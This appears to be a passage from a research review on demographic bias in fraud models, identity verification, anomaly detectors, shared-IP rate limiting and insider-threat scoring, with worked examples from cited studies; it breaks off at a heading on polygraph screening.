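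The researchers assigned each applicant to one of two invented groups, A or B, to create a particular kind of bias in the data, and repeated this ten times for each kind. They therefore knew the cause of every gap, which is rarely possible with real groups. But the gaps don't measure how the bank's model treated women, older people or migrants.

When fraud was two or four times as common in group A, the models wrongly flagged more of A's honest applicants and missed fewer of its fraudsters, as Chouldechova's identity predicts when precision is equal. In this case, the researchers could balance the error rates simply by hiding the group from the model or by equalising the groups' fraud rates in the data.

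Those corrections failed when fraud was equally common in both groups but harder to recognise in A. The researchers added two inputs that separated fraudsters from honest applicants well in B and poorly in A. The model then flagged more honest people and missed more fraudsters in A than in B. Equalising the fraud rates did not help because they were already equal. Hiding the group from the model widened the gap in false positive rates, probably because a model given the group can learn to rely less on the two inputs for A, while a model without that information applies B's pattern to everyone.

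Error rates could also differ by age. Pombal and colleagues explain that fraudsters tend to use fake email addresses and pose as older people, who have larger credit limits. A suspicious email address is then a better sign of fraud among applicants who claim to be older, so a model might make more mistakes about younger ones even if both age groups had the same fraud rate.

Wrong labels could hurt a group or help it. When the researchers relabelled enough of A's honest applicants as fraudsters to double its recorded fraud rate, the models flagged too many honest people in A. In another experiment, A actually had twice as much fraud, and the researchers relabelled some of its fraudsters as honest until the recorded rates matched. The models' error rates were then roughly equal. An audit that finds equal error rates therefore doesn't show that the training labels were right.

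Even groups assigned at random sometimes had unequal error rates when one group was small. The models were fair on average, but individual models could be quite unfair to either group. If applications arrived evenly over the eight months, the test data held about 125,000 of them. A group making up 1% of applicants would then have about 1,250 people and about a dozen fraudsters, so missing one more fraudster would raise the group's miss rate by about eight percentage points. A bank that audits a small minority only once could easily mistake chance variation for a real gap, or fail to detect a real gap.

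### Payments

*Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues, 2024) compared men and women in two artificial datasets. Most of the researchers worked at Featurespace, which develops payment-fraud models. One dataset, Sparkov, simulates payments by 1,000 cardholders in 2019 and 2020, and its test set contained 556,000 payments. The other, from IBM, simulates card use over several decades, and its test set contained 4.8 million. The researchers set the threshold so that the models raised five false alarms for every fraud caught.

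At that threshold, the models caught similar shares of fraud against men and women. The false positive rates also looked similar until the researchers divided the gap between them by the higher rate.

The study counted a gap of more than 0.05, or five percentage points, as significant. For rare events, this threshold is as lenient as the five-point tolerance that Bell and colleagues used. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and women make half of the payments. The model catches every fraud, but it wrongly flags 1% of women's legitimate payments and none of men's. The gap in false positive rates would be one percentage point, so the model would pass. After normalisation, the gap would be 1, the largest possible.

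But the researchers kept the 0.05 cutoff for normalised gaps, where it is very strict. False positive rates of 1% and 0.94% would count as significant bias, though that difference would not have counted as notable in DWP's benefit audit. The IBM data also had a normalised gap of about 0.10 between men's and women's fraud rates. If precision and catch rates were equal for both sexes, that gap alone would produce a similar normalised gap in false positive rates. In the Sparkov data, the gap in fraud rates was only 0.024, so it can't fully explain a significant result there.

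The researchers also tried giving men and women separate thresholds, so that both groups had the same number of false alarms per fraud caught. At strict thresholds, the models caught noticeably different shares of the fraud against each sex. Removing sex from the inputs did not reduce the gaps, probably because other inputs acted as proxies for sex.

All of these results come from synthetic data. The simulation's designers chose how the simulated women shop, so a gap between the sexes may come from those choices. Kamalaruban and colleagues point out that their main findings held in both datasets, which gives some reassurance about how the measures behave but very little evidence about real customers.

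*A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) tested a model on IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of online payments. It compared how much the model's ten most important inputs contributed to the scores of four racial groups, inferred from billing postcodes, and found no significant differences. It did not compare how often the model was wrong about each group. Two groups could have the same average contributions and quite different false positive rates.

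### Fraud products in Latin America

For *Operationalizing Critical Data Approaches in Fraud Detection in Latin America*, Moritz and Kennedy (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners about two widely used products, one that verifies identities and one that scores payments. The company that made them had designed and trained both mainly on North American payment patterns. Mastercard, where Kennedy works, sponsored the study.

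At the launch in Latin America, the model rated nearly all of the region's internet addresses as high risk. The company soon fixed this, but one interviewee described a subtler version of the problem in the identity product. It raised the risk scores of people connecting from Brazil, because fraud is more common there, even if they had used the same connection many times before. Location helps predict fraud, but a customer's own history should usually be more informative, and a single global model may not give it enough weight.

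The products treated a stable address and phone number as signs of an honest customer, which put poor customers at a disadvantage. One client in Fortaleza, Brazil, served very poor people who often had prepaid phones, changed SIM cards frequently and had misspelled names in their records. The company's system could find only 5% of them. Another interviewee said that people without bank accounts and owners of tiny businesses "don't exist in our database", because the company had collected data mostly from richer customers who used digital services more.

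The company's own accuracy figures looked good while its clients complained. Clients often didn't report which payments had turned out to be fraudulent, so the company had little local data for retraining its models and probably little for detecting the models' mistakes.

Moritz and Kennedy did not measure error rates for any group, and some of the failures they describe are missed fraud rather than false alarms. Still, employees have little reason to invent faults in their employer's products, so the interviews are decent evidence about causes.

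### Checking faces and documents

Identity checks have better data, because testers can recruit volunteers who are known to be genuine and count how many the software rejects. Biometrics researchers call such a rejection a false negative, since the software failed to confirm a true match, but in fraud detection it would be called a false positive.

In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) worked with the US General Services Administration (GSA) to test five code-named products. The 3,991 participants used their own phones to photograph an identity document and take a selfie for each product. The researchers used repeated resampling to estimate how far a group's rejection rate might differ from the product's average by chance, and called a product inequitable if any group's rate fell outside that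 range.

| Product | Genuine users rejected | Range treated as equitable | Groups outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0% to 15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4% to 22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7% to 19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander users (rejected less) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3% to 21.3% | Black users and users with the darkest skin (rejected more) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9% to 61.3% | None |

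The label "equitable" is too generous for some of these results. Marmot could have rejected 6% of one group and 15% of another and still passed. The ranges were wider because only 576 participants were in the darkest skin category. Three more products had rejection rates for that category close to the upper limit. According to *Position* (2026), a paper about age-estimation models, US federal identity guidelines from 2025 don't allow any group's error rate to be more than 25% worse than the overall rate. For Marmot, the limit would be about 13.1%. This comparison is rough, because the guideline concerns biometric matching and the GSA figures cover the whole process, including the document check.

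The true rejection rates may also be higher, because the study included only people who completed all five checks, and those who gave up may have been less comfortable with the technology. Equal treatment isn't enough, since Hedgehog rejected more than half of genuine users without any group standing out.

Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that in Department of Homeland Security tests, 55% of the errors in matching selfies to documents arose when the software tried to extract the face from the document. Its *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that in the department's later test of 16 systems, a couple of vendors' software failed at this step more often for some demographic groups, but most vendors had low failure rates for everyone.

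Age mattered more in liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera rather than something like a photo or a mask. Active checks, which usually require the user to move, such as by turning their head, failed 9% of genuine users aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. Passive checks require no such action, and the median passive system made no errors on genuine users. Switching to passive checks might therefore help older customers, but a passive system also has to stop impostors. Paravision (2026), a vendor, says its product was the only passive one to meet all the department's thresholds in the 2025 test.

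The GSA study found no age or sex gap outside its ranges. *Designing and Generating Diverse, Equitable Face Image Datasets for Face Verification Tasks* (2025) found that face-matching models performed worse on female faces. However, the faces were computer-generated, so the result doesn't show how often real women are rejected.

Deepfake detectors, which look for AI-generated or altered faces, can also reject a real face. In *FairReL*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Xception, a standard detector, labelled real Black women's faces as fake over three times as often as real white men's. They traced part of the problem to the kind of detail that detectors use. Demographic groups differed most in coarse patterns such as skin tone and lighting, while signs of forgery were stronger in fine texture and edges. A detector trained on too few faces from some groups can mistake these group differences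 for signs of forgery.

More accurate deepfake detectors were not reliably fairer. Each detector was compared on the larger of two gaps between groups, one in the false positive rate and the other in the share of fakes caught. On the hardest of three unfamiliar datasets, this gap was 41 percentage points for GenD, the most accurate detector, and 37 for Xception. Training with fairness constraints narrowed these gaps. The tests used research videos of people in six combinations of sex and race, so they don't show how often a bank's detector would turn away a real customer, or whether age matters.

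### Money-laundering alerts

Banks also screen customers for money laundering and sanctions. Sanctions software compares their names with official lists and allows for different spellings. Someone with the same name as a listed person can trigger an alert without having done anything unusual. The risk should be higher in communities where many people share a few surnames, or where a name has several spellings in the Latin alphabet. This is an inference from how the matching works, not a measured disparity.

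Other models score customers on their transactions, and investigators look into the high scores. If an investigator suspects money laundering, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the authorities and may close the account. Banks sometimes file defensively, on thin evidence, to avoid blame later. Google Cloud's *Evaluate model fairness*, part of the documentation for a model that detects money laundering, lists bias in defensive reports and account closures as a possible cause of unequal error rates. If investigators report one group on weaker evidence, the next model learns to score that group as riskier and sends investigators more of its members. Pombal and colleagues produced the first half of this loop by falsely labelling honest applicants in group A as fraudsters.

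An ordinary fairness audit could miss the problem, or even make the group harmed more appear to be harmed less. Google Cloud suggests, as one option, counting a customer as high risk if an investigation led the bank to start closing the account. Suppose a model flags 100 innocent customers in each of two equally large groups, and investigators wrongly close 20 accounts in group A and five in group B. The audit would count those closures as correct flags, leaving 80 false positives in A and 95 in B. Group A would appear to have the lower false positive rate, even though it had four times as many wrongful closures. Google Cloud recommends reviewing past investigations for bias and choosing some new ones at random, but it gives no figures on how common the problem is.

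### How many organisations test for bias

The *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026), by the software company SAS and the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, found that 75% of the fraud professionals surveyed considered bias an important factor in deciding whether to adopt generative AI. Only 18% said their organisation tests its AI fraud models for bias or fairness. The association sent the survey to 77,392 members and received 713 usable replies, under 1%. A quarter of the respondents worked for government, regulators or law enforcement.

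The 75% and 18% come from questions about different things, so the contrast between them is less damning than it looks. Only 25% of organisations used AI or machine learning to analyse fraud data. If the 18% is a share of all organisations, as many as 72% of those with such models may be testing them. If it is a share of only those with models, 82% of them are not testing. SAS doesn't specify which, and a "yes" could mean anything from a single check of the training data to regular comparisons of error rates.

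## Why do anomaly detectors flag minorities?

An anomaly detector flags whatever is rare in its data, and the ordinary behaviour of a small group is often rare. A fraud model trained on labelled cases can learn that an unusual pattern is harmless. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that in models of this kind, even severe underrepresentation of one group barely changed the share of positive cases the model identified in either group. An anomaly detector usually has no labels to show which rare patterns are harmless, so it can flag a group's behaviour just because the group is small.

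### How ordinary behaviour comes to look rare

Suppose a bank monitors the monthly transfers of 1,000 customers, none of whom has done anything wrong. The 950 customers in the large group send between £1 and £950, with one customer at each whole pound. The 50 in the small group send more, perhaps because they support relatives abroad. Their transfers start at £2,000 and are spaced £19 apart, so they cover about as wide a range as the large group's.

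Some detectors score each person by the distance to their k-th nearest neighbour. With k = 5, a customer in the middle of the large group has two neighbours £1 away, two £2 away and two £3 away, so the fifth nearest is £3 away. In the middle of the small group, the fifth nearest is £57 away, 19 times as far, because one nineteenth as many people cover the same range. Even at the edge of the large group, the fifth nearest is only £5 away. If the bank flags the 50 customers with the highest scores, it flags the whole small group and nobody else, so the false positive rate is 100% in the small group and zero in the large one.

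If the bank uses two measures of behaviour instead of one, each group covers an area rather than a line. Each member of the small group then has 19 times as much area as a member of the large one, so their neighbours are √19, or about 4.4, times as far away. If both groups form regular grids, everyone in the small group still scores higher than anyone in the large one despite this smaller ratio, so the detector flags the same 50 people.

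Local density methods are designed to allow for sparse regions. The best known, the Local Outlier Factor (LOF), divides the average density around a person's k nearest neighbours by the density around that person. A score near 1 means the person is about as isolated as their neighbours. With k = 5, LOF would treat the bank's two groups alike, because members of the small group have neighbours who are as spread out as they are. But with k = 60, each member of the small group has only 49 fellow members, so the other 11 neighbours come from the large group, where people are much closer together. The small group's scores rise to about 7 while the large group's stay near 1, and the bank again flags all 50 members of the small group.

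*Fair Outlier Detection* (P and Abraham, 2020) describes a milder case, a dataset that is 75% male and in which people of the same sex tend to have similar records. A woman with unusual behaviour will have many male neighbours, who differ from her in other ways too. Her neighbourhood is looser than that of an equally unusual man, so her score is higher. The reverse can also happen if the designers choose a distance measure with only the main groups in mind. A small group's records may then end up in a tight cluster, and LOF will miss the group's real outliers.

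Reconstruction methods use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The worse the reconstruction, the higher the anomaly score. Training minimises the total squared error over all the records, so the large group has more influence on what the network learns. The simplest version would store a single value for everyone. For the bank's customers, the best value is the overall average, £575, which is about £100 from the large group's average and £1,890 from the small group's. The small group is again 19 times as far away, so its squared error is 361 times as large. A real autoencoder can store many patterns, but fitting 950 people well still reduces the total error more than fitting 50.

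As with fraud models, removing group membership from the data does not solve this problem, because other features still act as proxies for membership. The same problem could affect employees whose hours or duties differ from those of most of their colleagues.

### How large the effect is in experiments

In *FAIROD*, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021) measured the effect using an autoencoder and then tried to remove it with their own method, FairOD. They arranged four real datasets so that the larger group was four times the size of the smaller one and 5% of each group were true anomalies.

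| Data and smaller group | Flag rates before (larger, smaller group) | Flag rates with FairOD (larger, smaller group) |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets, African-American dialect | 3.69%, 10.15% | 4.88%, 5.32% |
| Credit card customers, aged 25 or under | 4.45%, 6.40% | 4.68%, 6.60% |
| US census records, women | 3.58%, 4.33% | 4.97%, 5.11% |
| Internet ads, random group | 2.86%, 3.18% | 4.99%, 5.00% |

The anomalies in the first dataset were abusive tweets. Since only 5% of the tweets in African-American dialect were abusive, the original detector must have wrongly flagged at least 5.4% of the harmless ones. For the other tweets, the figure can't have been higher than 3.9%.

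The last dataset had no real groups, so Shekhar and colleagues assigned membership at random. The original detector flagged the two groups at similar rates, although one was four times the size of the other. A group's small size therefore seems to matter mainly when the group also behaves differently.

An anomaly detector can flag one group more often than another even when neither is rarer in the training data. In *Towards Fair Deep Anomaly Detection*, Zhang and Davidson (2021) trained a detector on 6,000 images of handwritten digits and 6,000 copies with the colours inverted. In testing, it flagged 743 images of one kind and 1,041 of the other. They also tried equalising groups of different sizes by removing members of the larger group from the training data. This usually reduced the disparity a little, but increased it on a dataset that had originally contained nine times as many digits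 from one source as from the other.

In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) looked for other causes by simulating two groups of 1,000 people with equal base rates and introducing one kind of bias at a time. They removed up to 80% of one group, removed only its true outliers, made its measurements noisier, or had some members misreport their group. They tested LOF, an ordinary autoencoder, FairOD and isolation forest, which scores records by how few random cuts separate them from the rest. All four had fairness problems, though each was vulnerable to different biases. Ding and colleagues argue that these problems come mainly from a mismatch between a detector's assumptions and the data, which can arise even when the data are accurate. For example, if incomes vary more in one group, that group will have more extreme values regardless of how many of its members are in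 the dataset.

### Attempts to remove the effect

P and Abraham's repair, FairLOF, was an early attempt to build fairness into an outlier detector. It shortens the neighbour distances of people whose neighbours mostly belong to other groups. In the usual case, where LOF flags too few members of the largest group, FairLOF multiplies the distance to the k-th neighbour by

1 − λ × W × D × V.

V is the share of the person's neighbours who belong to other groups, and D is the share of the dataset that belongs to the person's own group. W increases with the shortfall in flags on the largest group, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. P and Abraham included D to avoid overcorrecting very small groups, but rarity affects these groups most. With their settings and a single protected attribute, W stays below 2, so the correction always shortens distances by less than 10% for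 a group that makes up 5% of the data.

P and Abraham tested FairLOF on four datasets, the largest with 48,842 people. When FairLOF kept about 95% of LOF's original list of outliers, the gap between the groups' shares of the list and their shares of the dataset fell by about 30% on average. A stronger correction, which kept about 89% of the list, reduced this gap by only 28% but did better on a second measure of fairness. The datasets had no labels for true outliers, so they judged quality by how closely the results matched LOF's. That comparison doesn't measure how well either version finds wrongdoing.

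FairOD changes what the autoencoder minimises. Its objective has three parts:

α × reconstruction error + (1 − α) × |correlation between score and group| + γ × ranking loss.

The correlation term makes the groups' scores more similar. A detector could satisfy this term alone by flagging people at random, since that also gives equal flag rates, a problem Shekhar and colleagues call "laziness". The ranking loss therefore penalises changes to how the original detector ranked people within each group, especially near the top. FairOD uses group membership only in training, whereas FairLOF also needs it to score people, which may be unlawful in areas such as employment.

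FairOD nearly closed the gap in the tweets but barely changed the one in the credit card data. Shekhar and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a true anomaly scores higher than a normal record, so 0.5 is no better than chance. FairOD's AUC roughly matched the original detector's, but for the tweets this is a small achievement because the original scored only 0.57 in one group and 0.55 in the other.

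Zhang and Davidson's method, Deep Fair SVDD, trains two networks against each other. One maps normal records close to a central point, so that anything far from that point counts as anomalous. The other predicts each record's group from the first network's output, and the first is trained to make those predictions fail. On the COMPAS data, with reoffending as the anomaly, an ordinary detector flagged 198 people in one racial category and 336 in the other, while the fair version flagged 263 and 271. On all four datasets tested, the fair version's lower flag rate was at least 80% of its higher one. AUC fell slightly on three of them and rose slightly on the fourth, a set of celebrity photographs in which "plain" faces were the anomalies.

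Both methods did less well in later tests. *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared them with a new method, FairAD, on datasets where one group was between four and 18 times as large as the other. The second column below shows the share of anomalies an operator would catch by placing the same number of flags at random, calculated from the dataset sizes.

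| Dataset | Random flags | FairOD | Deep Fair SVDD | FairAD | FairAD's gap between groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from two sources | 12.4% | 12.2% | 15.5% | 67.2% | 3.7 |
| Digits, some inverted | 6.4% | 7.7% | 12.5% | 72.4% | 6.8 |
| COMPAS | 16.4% | 16.6% | 15.3% | 34.4% | 5.8 |
| Celebrity photographs | 10.2% | 8.9% | 10.2% | 11.9% | 4.7 |

FairOD did no better than chance on most of these datasets, even though it includes a term meant to prevent laziness. Wu and colleagues were proposing a rival method, so they may have tuned the older ones less carefully. Still, the results suggest that the small losses in the original studies may not hold on new data.

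FairAD changes an autoencoder in two ways. It weights each group's reconstruction error separately, so that the large group no longer dominates, and adjusts the weights according to how well the model fits each group. It also adds a term that pulls the two groups' compressed records together while spreading out the records within each group. On the digits from two sources, FairAD caught slightly more anomalies than the best detector that ignored fairness, which had a 41-point gap between the groups. On the photographs, FairAD was barely better than chance.

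The last column of the table compares only the share of anomalies caught in each group. For the digits from two sources, Wu and colleagues also give the number of correct and incorrect flags, which is enough to calculate the false positive rates. FairAD wrongly flagged 2.6% of normal digits in the large group and 9.3% in the small one. NSNMF, a method that ignores fairness, wrongly flagged 1.4% in the large group and 41% in the small one. FairAD is a big improvement, but it was still more than three times as likely to flag a normal digit in the small group as one in the large group.

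More recent work often uses another measure of fairness. In a small demonstration on COMPAS, *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025) penalises differences in training error between age groups, then compares AUC for people on either side of age 25. Equal AUC is a weak guarantee, because a detector could rank the wrongdoers correctly within both groups and still score everyone in one group above everyone in the other. *Enhancing Fairness in Autoencoders for Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) extends fair autoencoders to networks of connected records, such as accounts that send each other money.

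### Are equal flag rates the right target?

Yuan and Wu (2022) point out in *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* that the fair detectors they surveyed aimed only for equal flag rates. That is the right target if the groups have equal base rates. If they don't, a decision-maker can equalise selection rates by arbitrarily selecting people who do not qualify, according to *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions. In security, this would mean flagging innocent people.

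Suppose 2% of one group and 6% of another are committing fraud, and an agency flags 6% of each. In the second group, a perfect detector would flag every fraudster and no innocent people. In the first, it would flag every fraudster and then have to flag about 4% of the innocent members to reach 6%. Everyone wrongly flagged would come from the group with less fraud, which could well be the minority. Shekhar and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both groups in their experiments the same base rate.

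P and Abraham reply by appealing to luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose. They argue that because nobody chooses their ethnicity, the inconvenience of being flagged should fall on ethnic groups in proportion to their size, even if wrongdoing is more common in some of them. This is a good reason not to burden innocent people for what others in their group have done. But it seems to support equal false positive rates more than equal flag rates, since equal false positive rates would protect the innocent people in both groups.

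A more practical reply is that measuring false positive rates requires labels. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2021) give this reason in *Fairness-aware Outlier Ensemble* for using a measure that doesn't need them. Their method combines several detectors to bring the groups' average scores closer together while keeping scores near their original values, especially for the highest-scoring people. An operator can compare scores or flag rates before investigating anyone. If there is no reason to think that base rates differ, a large gap in flag rates is a warning sign worth acting on. Waiting for labels can also let the bias reinforce itself if investigators use the flagged cases to train the next model, as with money-laundering alerts.

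*Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Anomaly Detection* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes testing whether a person would have received the same result if they had belonged to another group. The method has to generate data for that imaginary case, so the answer depends on its assumptions about how group membership affects behaviour.

### Shared internet addresses

In network security, the group harmed is often the people in one country or the users of one type of connection. Many defences rely on the IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. IPv4, the older but still common kind, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and the largest blocks went to organisations in North America and Europe decades ago. Internet providers with too few addresses have hundreds or even thousands of customers share each one.

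Blocklists, rate limits and some anomaly detectors treat each IP address as one user. If a website allows each address 100 requests a minute, a single household will rarely reach the limit, but 200 people sharing an address will exceed it if each makes one request in the same minute. The cause differs slightly from the rarity in the bank example, because here the tool counts a crowd as one very active person, but in both cases the majority's circumstances define what counts as normal.

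Cloudflare researchers Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues (2025) found in *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing* that shared addresses sent 16 times as many requests as unshared ones. In *One IP address, many users* (2025), Giotsas and Fayed reported that websites using Cloudflare rate-limited shared addresses three times as often. Greater bot activity does not explain the difference. The median share of requests that Cloudflare classified as bot traffic was 4.8% for shared addresses and 4.7% for unshared ones, and the mean was lower for shared addresses (7% against 13.1%).

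The threefold ratio is based on addresses, and one limit on a shared address can slow down hundreds of people, so the difference in the number of people affected is probably much larger. Cloudflare's own bot detection, which scores each request, did not appear to be biased against shared addresses. The problem came from rules that Cloudflare's customers had set for whole addresses.

Poorer regions are more exposed because they have fewer addresses per user and rely heavily on mobile networks, where sharing is common. Giotsas and Fayed found that a particularly large proportion of addresses in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia were shared. Each African address also appeared to serve more people. Giotsas and Fayed did not publish rate-limiting figures by country, so the regional disparity is an inference from where the shared addresses are, though a fairly safe one.

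Shared addresses can attract suspicion for other reasons. In *Sudden surge in CGNAT blacklisting* (Miller, 2025), a network operator describes how blocks of addresses, most of them shared by 32 to 256 customers each, were suddenly labeled "VPN" or "proxy" within two weeks. People choose to use VPNs and proxies to route or hide their traffic, but customers usually don't know that their provider has put them behind a shared address. Other addresses with 256 customers each did not have this problem, and the operator could not explain the difference.

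Cloudflare proposes identifying shared addresses and setting limits that allow for the number of people behind them. Its classifier uses signs of many users, such as a wide variety of browsers and destinations, and was 98% accurate on test data. Most of its errors involved misclassifying VPN or proxy addresses as providers' shared ones, so higher limits would also benefit some people who had chosen to hide their address.

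## What is known about bias in insider-threat scoring?

Hardly anyone has measured bias in insider-threat scoring. No employer or vendor appears to have published an audit of a working tool that compares flags or errors between demographic groups. The nearest thing to one is a remark in *Facade* by Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), who describe a detector that Google has used on its workforce since 2018 and say they check that certain categories of employees are not over-represented. The other evidence is indirect and suggests that these tools could easily be biased, without showing how biased any of them are.

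### How employers score staff

*Employees as Risks* (Christl, 2024) examines the documentation and marketing of products from Microsoft and Forcepoint, a US security company. The software collects logs of what employees do, such as the files they copy, the websites they visit, the messages they send and the times they enter the building. It learns how people across the organisation usually behave and treats departures from this as anomalies. It also looks for specific warning signs. Microsoft suggests watching "disgruntled employees" who have had poor reviews or been demoted, and Forcepoint offered to assess whether someone was in financial distress or planning to leave. The software turns all this into a risk score, ranks employees by it and alerts security staff, who can go through a person's past activity. Christl documented what the products can do but not how many employers use each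 function.

Suppose a tool adds 30 points for copying an unusual number of files, 20 for a poor review and 15 for logging in at midnight, and opens a case at 60 points. An employee with all three indicators gets 65 points, so the tool opens a case. A colleague who copies the same files in the daytime after a good review gets 30 points and no case, so the review and login time determine whose copying is checked.

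Google's Facade relies less on this kind of information. One neural network summarises the employee's role, team, projects and meetings, and others summarise each action, mainly by who else has used the same document or database. Facade rates an action as more suspicious the further apart the two summaries are. Because Google has few confirmed attacks to train the system on, the researchers used ordinary activity and artificial examples of suspicious activity.

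Facade also discards a suspicious event if several employees with similar colleagues did something similar at about the same time. This probably helps people in large teams more than people with few comparable colleagues, who could still be more likely to be flagged. But inputs about a person's work seem less likely to introduce bias than inputs about their debts or mood.

### Why there are no published error rates

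Confirmed insiders are so rare that an employer can't estimate miss rates by group. If it knows of five cases, some groups may have none.

The rarity of insider attacks is a weaker excuse for not publishing how often each group is flagged. Kantchelian and colleagues designed Facade for about ten investigations a day in a workforce of over 100,000. That would be 2,500 investigations over 250 working days, nearly all of them presumably of innocent people. If flags fell evenly, a group making up 2% of staff would receive about 50. If it received 100, chance would be an unlikely explanation unless a few people accounted for many of the flags. When wrongdoing is this rare, a group's flag rate is almost the same as its false positive rate.

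Employers have other reasons to keep quiet. The logs are confidential, details of the system could help an insider evade it, and a published disparity could be used against them in a discrimination lawsuit.

Many outside researchers use the CERT dataset from Carnegie Mellon University. Its employees are simulated, and software generates their ordinary activity by sampling from assumed probabilities. Kantchelian and colleagues warn that real staff are much less predictable, so tests on CERT may understate false positives. The dataset is even less suitable for measuring bias, because any difference between groups of simulated employees would come from the designers' assumptions.

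Some research analyses men and women separately, but not to test for bias. Hersyah, Hossain and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Nexus*, trained models to recognise narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and proposed screening applicants for cloud administrator jobs for these traits. They report accuracy of about 98% for both sexes. But their data came from a survey in which people looked at pairs of faces and guessed who had more of each trait, so the result shows that the models can reproduce strangers' guesses, not that they can identify insiders.

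### Indicators that could act as proxies

The table shows how common or plausible indicators could affect some groups more than others. It is based on reasoning about how the indicators would work, not on measurements of any employer's tool.

| Indicator | Innocent explanation | Who might be flagged more |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign travel and contacts | Visiting or calling relatives | Immigrants and their children |
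| Unusual hours | Childcare, prayer times, colleagues in another time zone | Parents, some religious groups, staff abroad |
| Financial stress | Low pay, supporting relatives | Lower-paid staff, groups with less family wealth |
| Medical leave, then a burst of activity | Catching up after illness or childbirth | Disabled staff, women |
| Poor reviews or demotion | An unfair manager | Any group the manager underrates |

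A proxy can still be useful, since debt can give someone a motive to sell secrets. But an indicator may be strong evidence in one group and weak evidence in another, as with the account applications that Pombal and colleagues studied. Suppose 80% of insiders have frequent foreign contacts, compared with 5% of innocent employees without family abroad and 60% of innocent employees with family abroad. Foreign contacts then multiply the odds that someone is an insider by 16 for employees without family abroad, but by only 1.3 for those with family abroad. A tool that gives everyone the same points for foreign contacts will greatly overstate the risk posed by people with relatives overseas.

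Comparing employees with their own past behavior helps with stable differences, because someone who has always worked at night no longer looks unusual. This comparison doesn't help when an innocent person's life changes, for instance after a birth or when a parent falls ill abroad.

Software that reads messages is another possible source of error. INSA, an association of US intelligence and national security organisations, suggests that AI could scan internal communications for early signs of disengagement. It also warns that AI can misinterpret behaviour, and that acting on false positives creates reputational and legal risks.

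### Counting suspicious attributes

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives the strongest indirect evidence that small differences between groups can become large ones. The paper models a system that counts how many suspicious attributes a person matches and flags anyone who reaches a threshold. Suppose the system monitors 1,000 attributes, an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one, and 15 matches trigger a flag. Because any 15 matches are enough, the system would flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people, even though it would be practically impossible for an innocent person to match 15 attributes chosen in advance.

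Pollanen also applied the rule to census records of 30,162 people, using 15 attributes that included high income, long working hours, a graduate degree, marriage and foreign birth. The data contain no known wrongdoers, so every flag counts as false. Among the race-and-sex groups compared, Asian and Pacific Islander men matched the most attributes on average (3.68) and Black women the fewest (1.49).

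| Matches required | Asian and Pacific Islander men flagged | Black women flagged | Ratio | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.6% | 16.9% | 4.1 | 53 |
| 4 | 51.3% | 5.9% | 8.7 | 45 |
| 5 | 34.3% | 2.2% | 15.5 | 32 |
| 6 | 19.5% | 0.6% | 30.3 | 19 |
| 7 | 7.7% | 0.07% | 107.1 | 8 |

A stricter threshold lowers both rates but widens the ratio between them. Seven matches is high but not extraordinary in a group that averages 3.7, and extremely unusual in a group that averages 1.5. Pollanen approximates the number of matches with a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. If a group's average is λ, the chance of exactly m matches is

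e^(−λ) × λ^m / m!

Dividing one group's chance by the other's cancels m! and leaves a constant times (λ₁/λ₂)^m. Since λ₁/λ₂ is 3.68/1.49, or about 2.5, each extra match multiplies the ratio of the two chances by about 2.5.

The ratio of 107 depends heavily on one woman's result. The percentages imply that 46 of 601 men and one of 1,399 women reached seven matches. If one more woman had done so, the ratio would have been about 54. The Poisson formula gives a ratio of about 90 for these two averages, so a very large ratio is not a fluke, but 107 should not be quoted as a precise figure.

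This is a model applied to census data, not an insider-threat system. Pollanen chose the attributes, and many of them are associated with success at work, which probably explains why white men averaged more matches than Black men. A list based on debts and poor performance reviews could easily reverse that order. Real tools also weight their indicators and monitor actions such as copying files.

Pollanen's claim that neither changing the threshold nor applying the usual fairness methods can remove the disparity seems too strong. If the system required seven matches from Asian and Pacific Islander men and four from Black women, it would flag 7.7% of those men and 5.9% of those women. Setting thresholds by race would probably be illegal in many countries, but an employer could instead drop or reweight the indicators that contribute most to the gap.

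An employer who tightens the threshold to spare its staff from false flags should expect those that remain to be concentrated in fewer groups. At eight matches, Asian and Pacific Islander men were 2% of the people in the data and received 17% of the flags. The widening ratio does not justify a lower threshold, because that would flag more innocent people in both groups.

Differences in monitoring can have the same effect as differences in behaviour. In another of Pollanen's examples, two neighbourhoods each have 100,000 innocent residents, but those in the more heavily watched one are four times as likely to match each attribute. A system that flags anyone who matches at least three of 100 attributes would flag about 1,400 people in the less watched neighbourhood and 32,300 in the other. Christl notes that some employees, such as those with poor reviews, can get extra scrutiny. If the software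 collects more data on them, they will also match more indicators by chance.

### Polygraph screening

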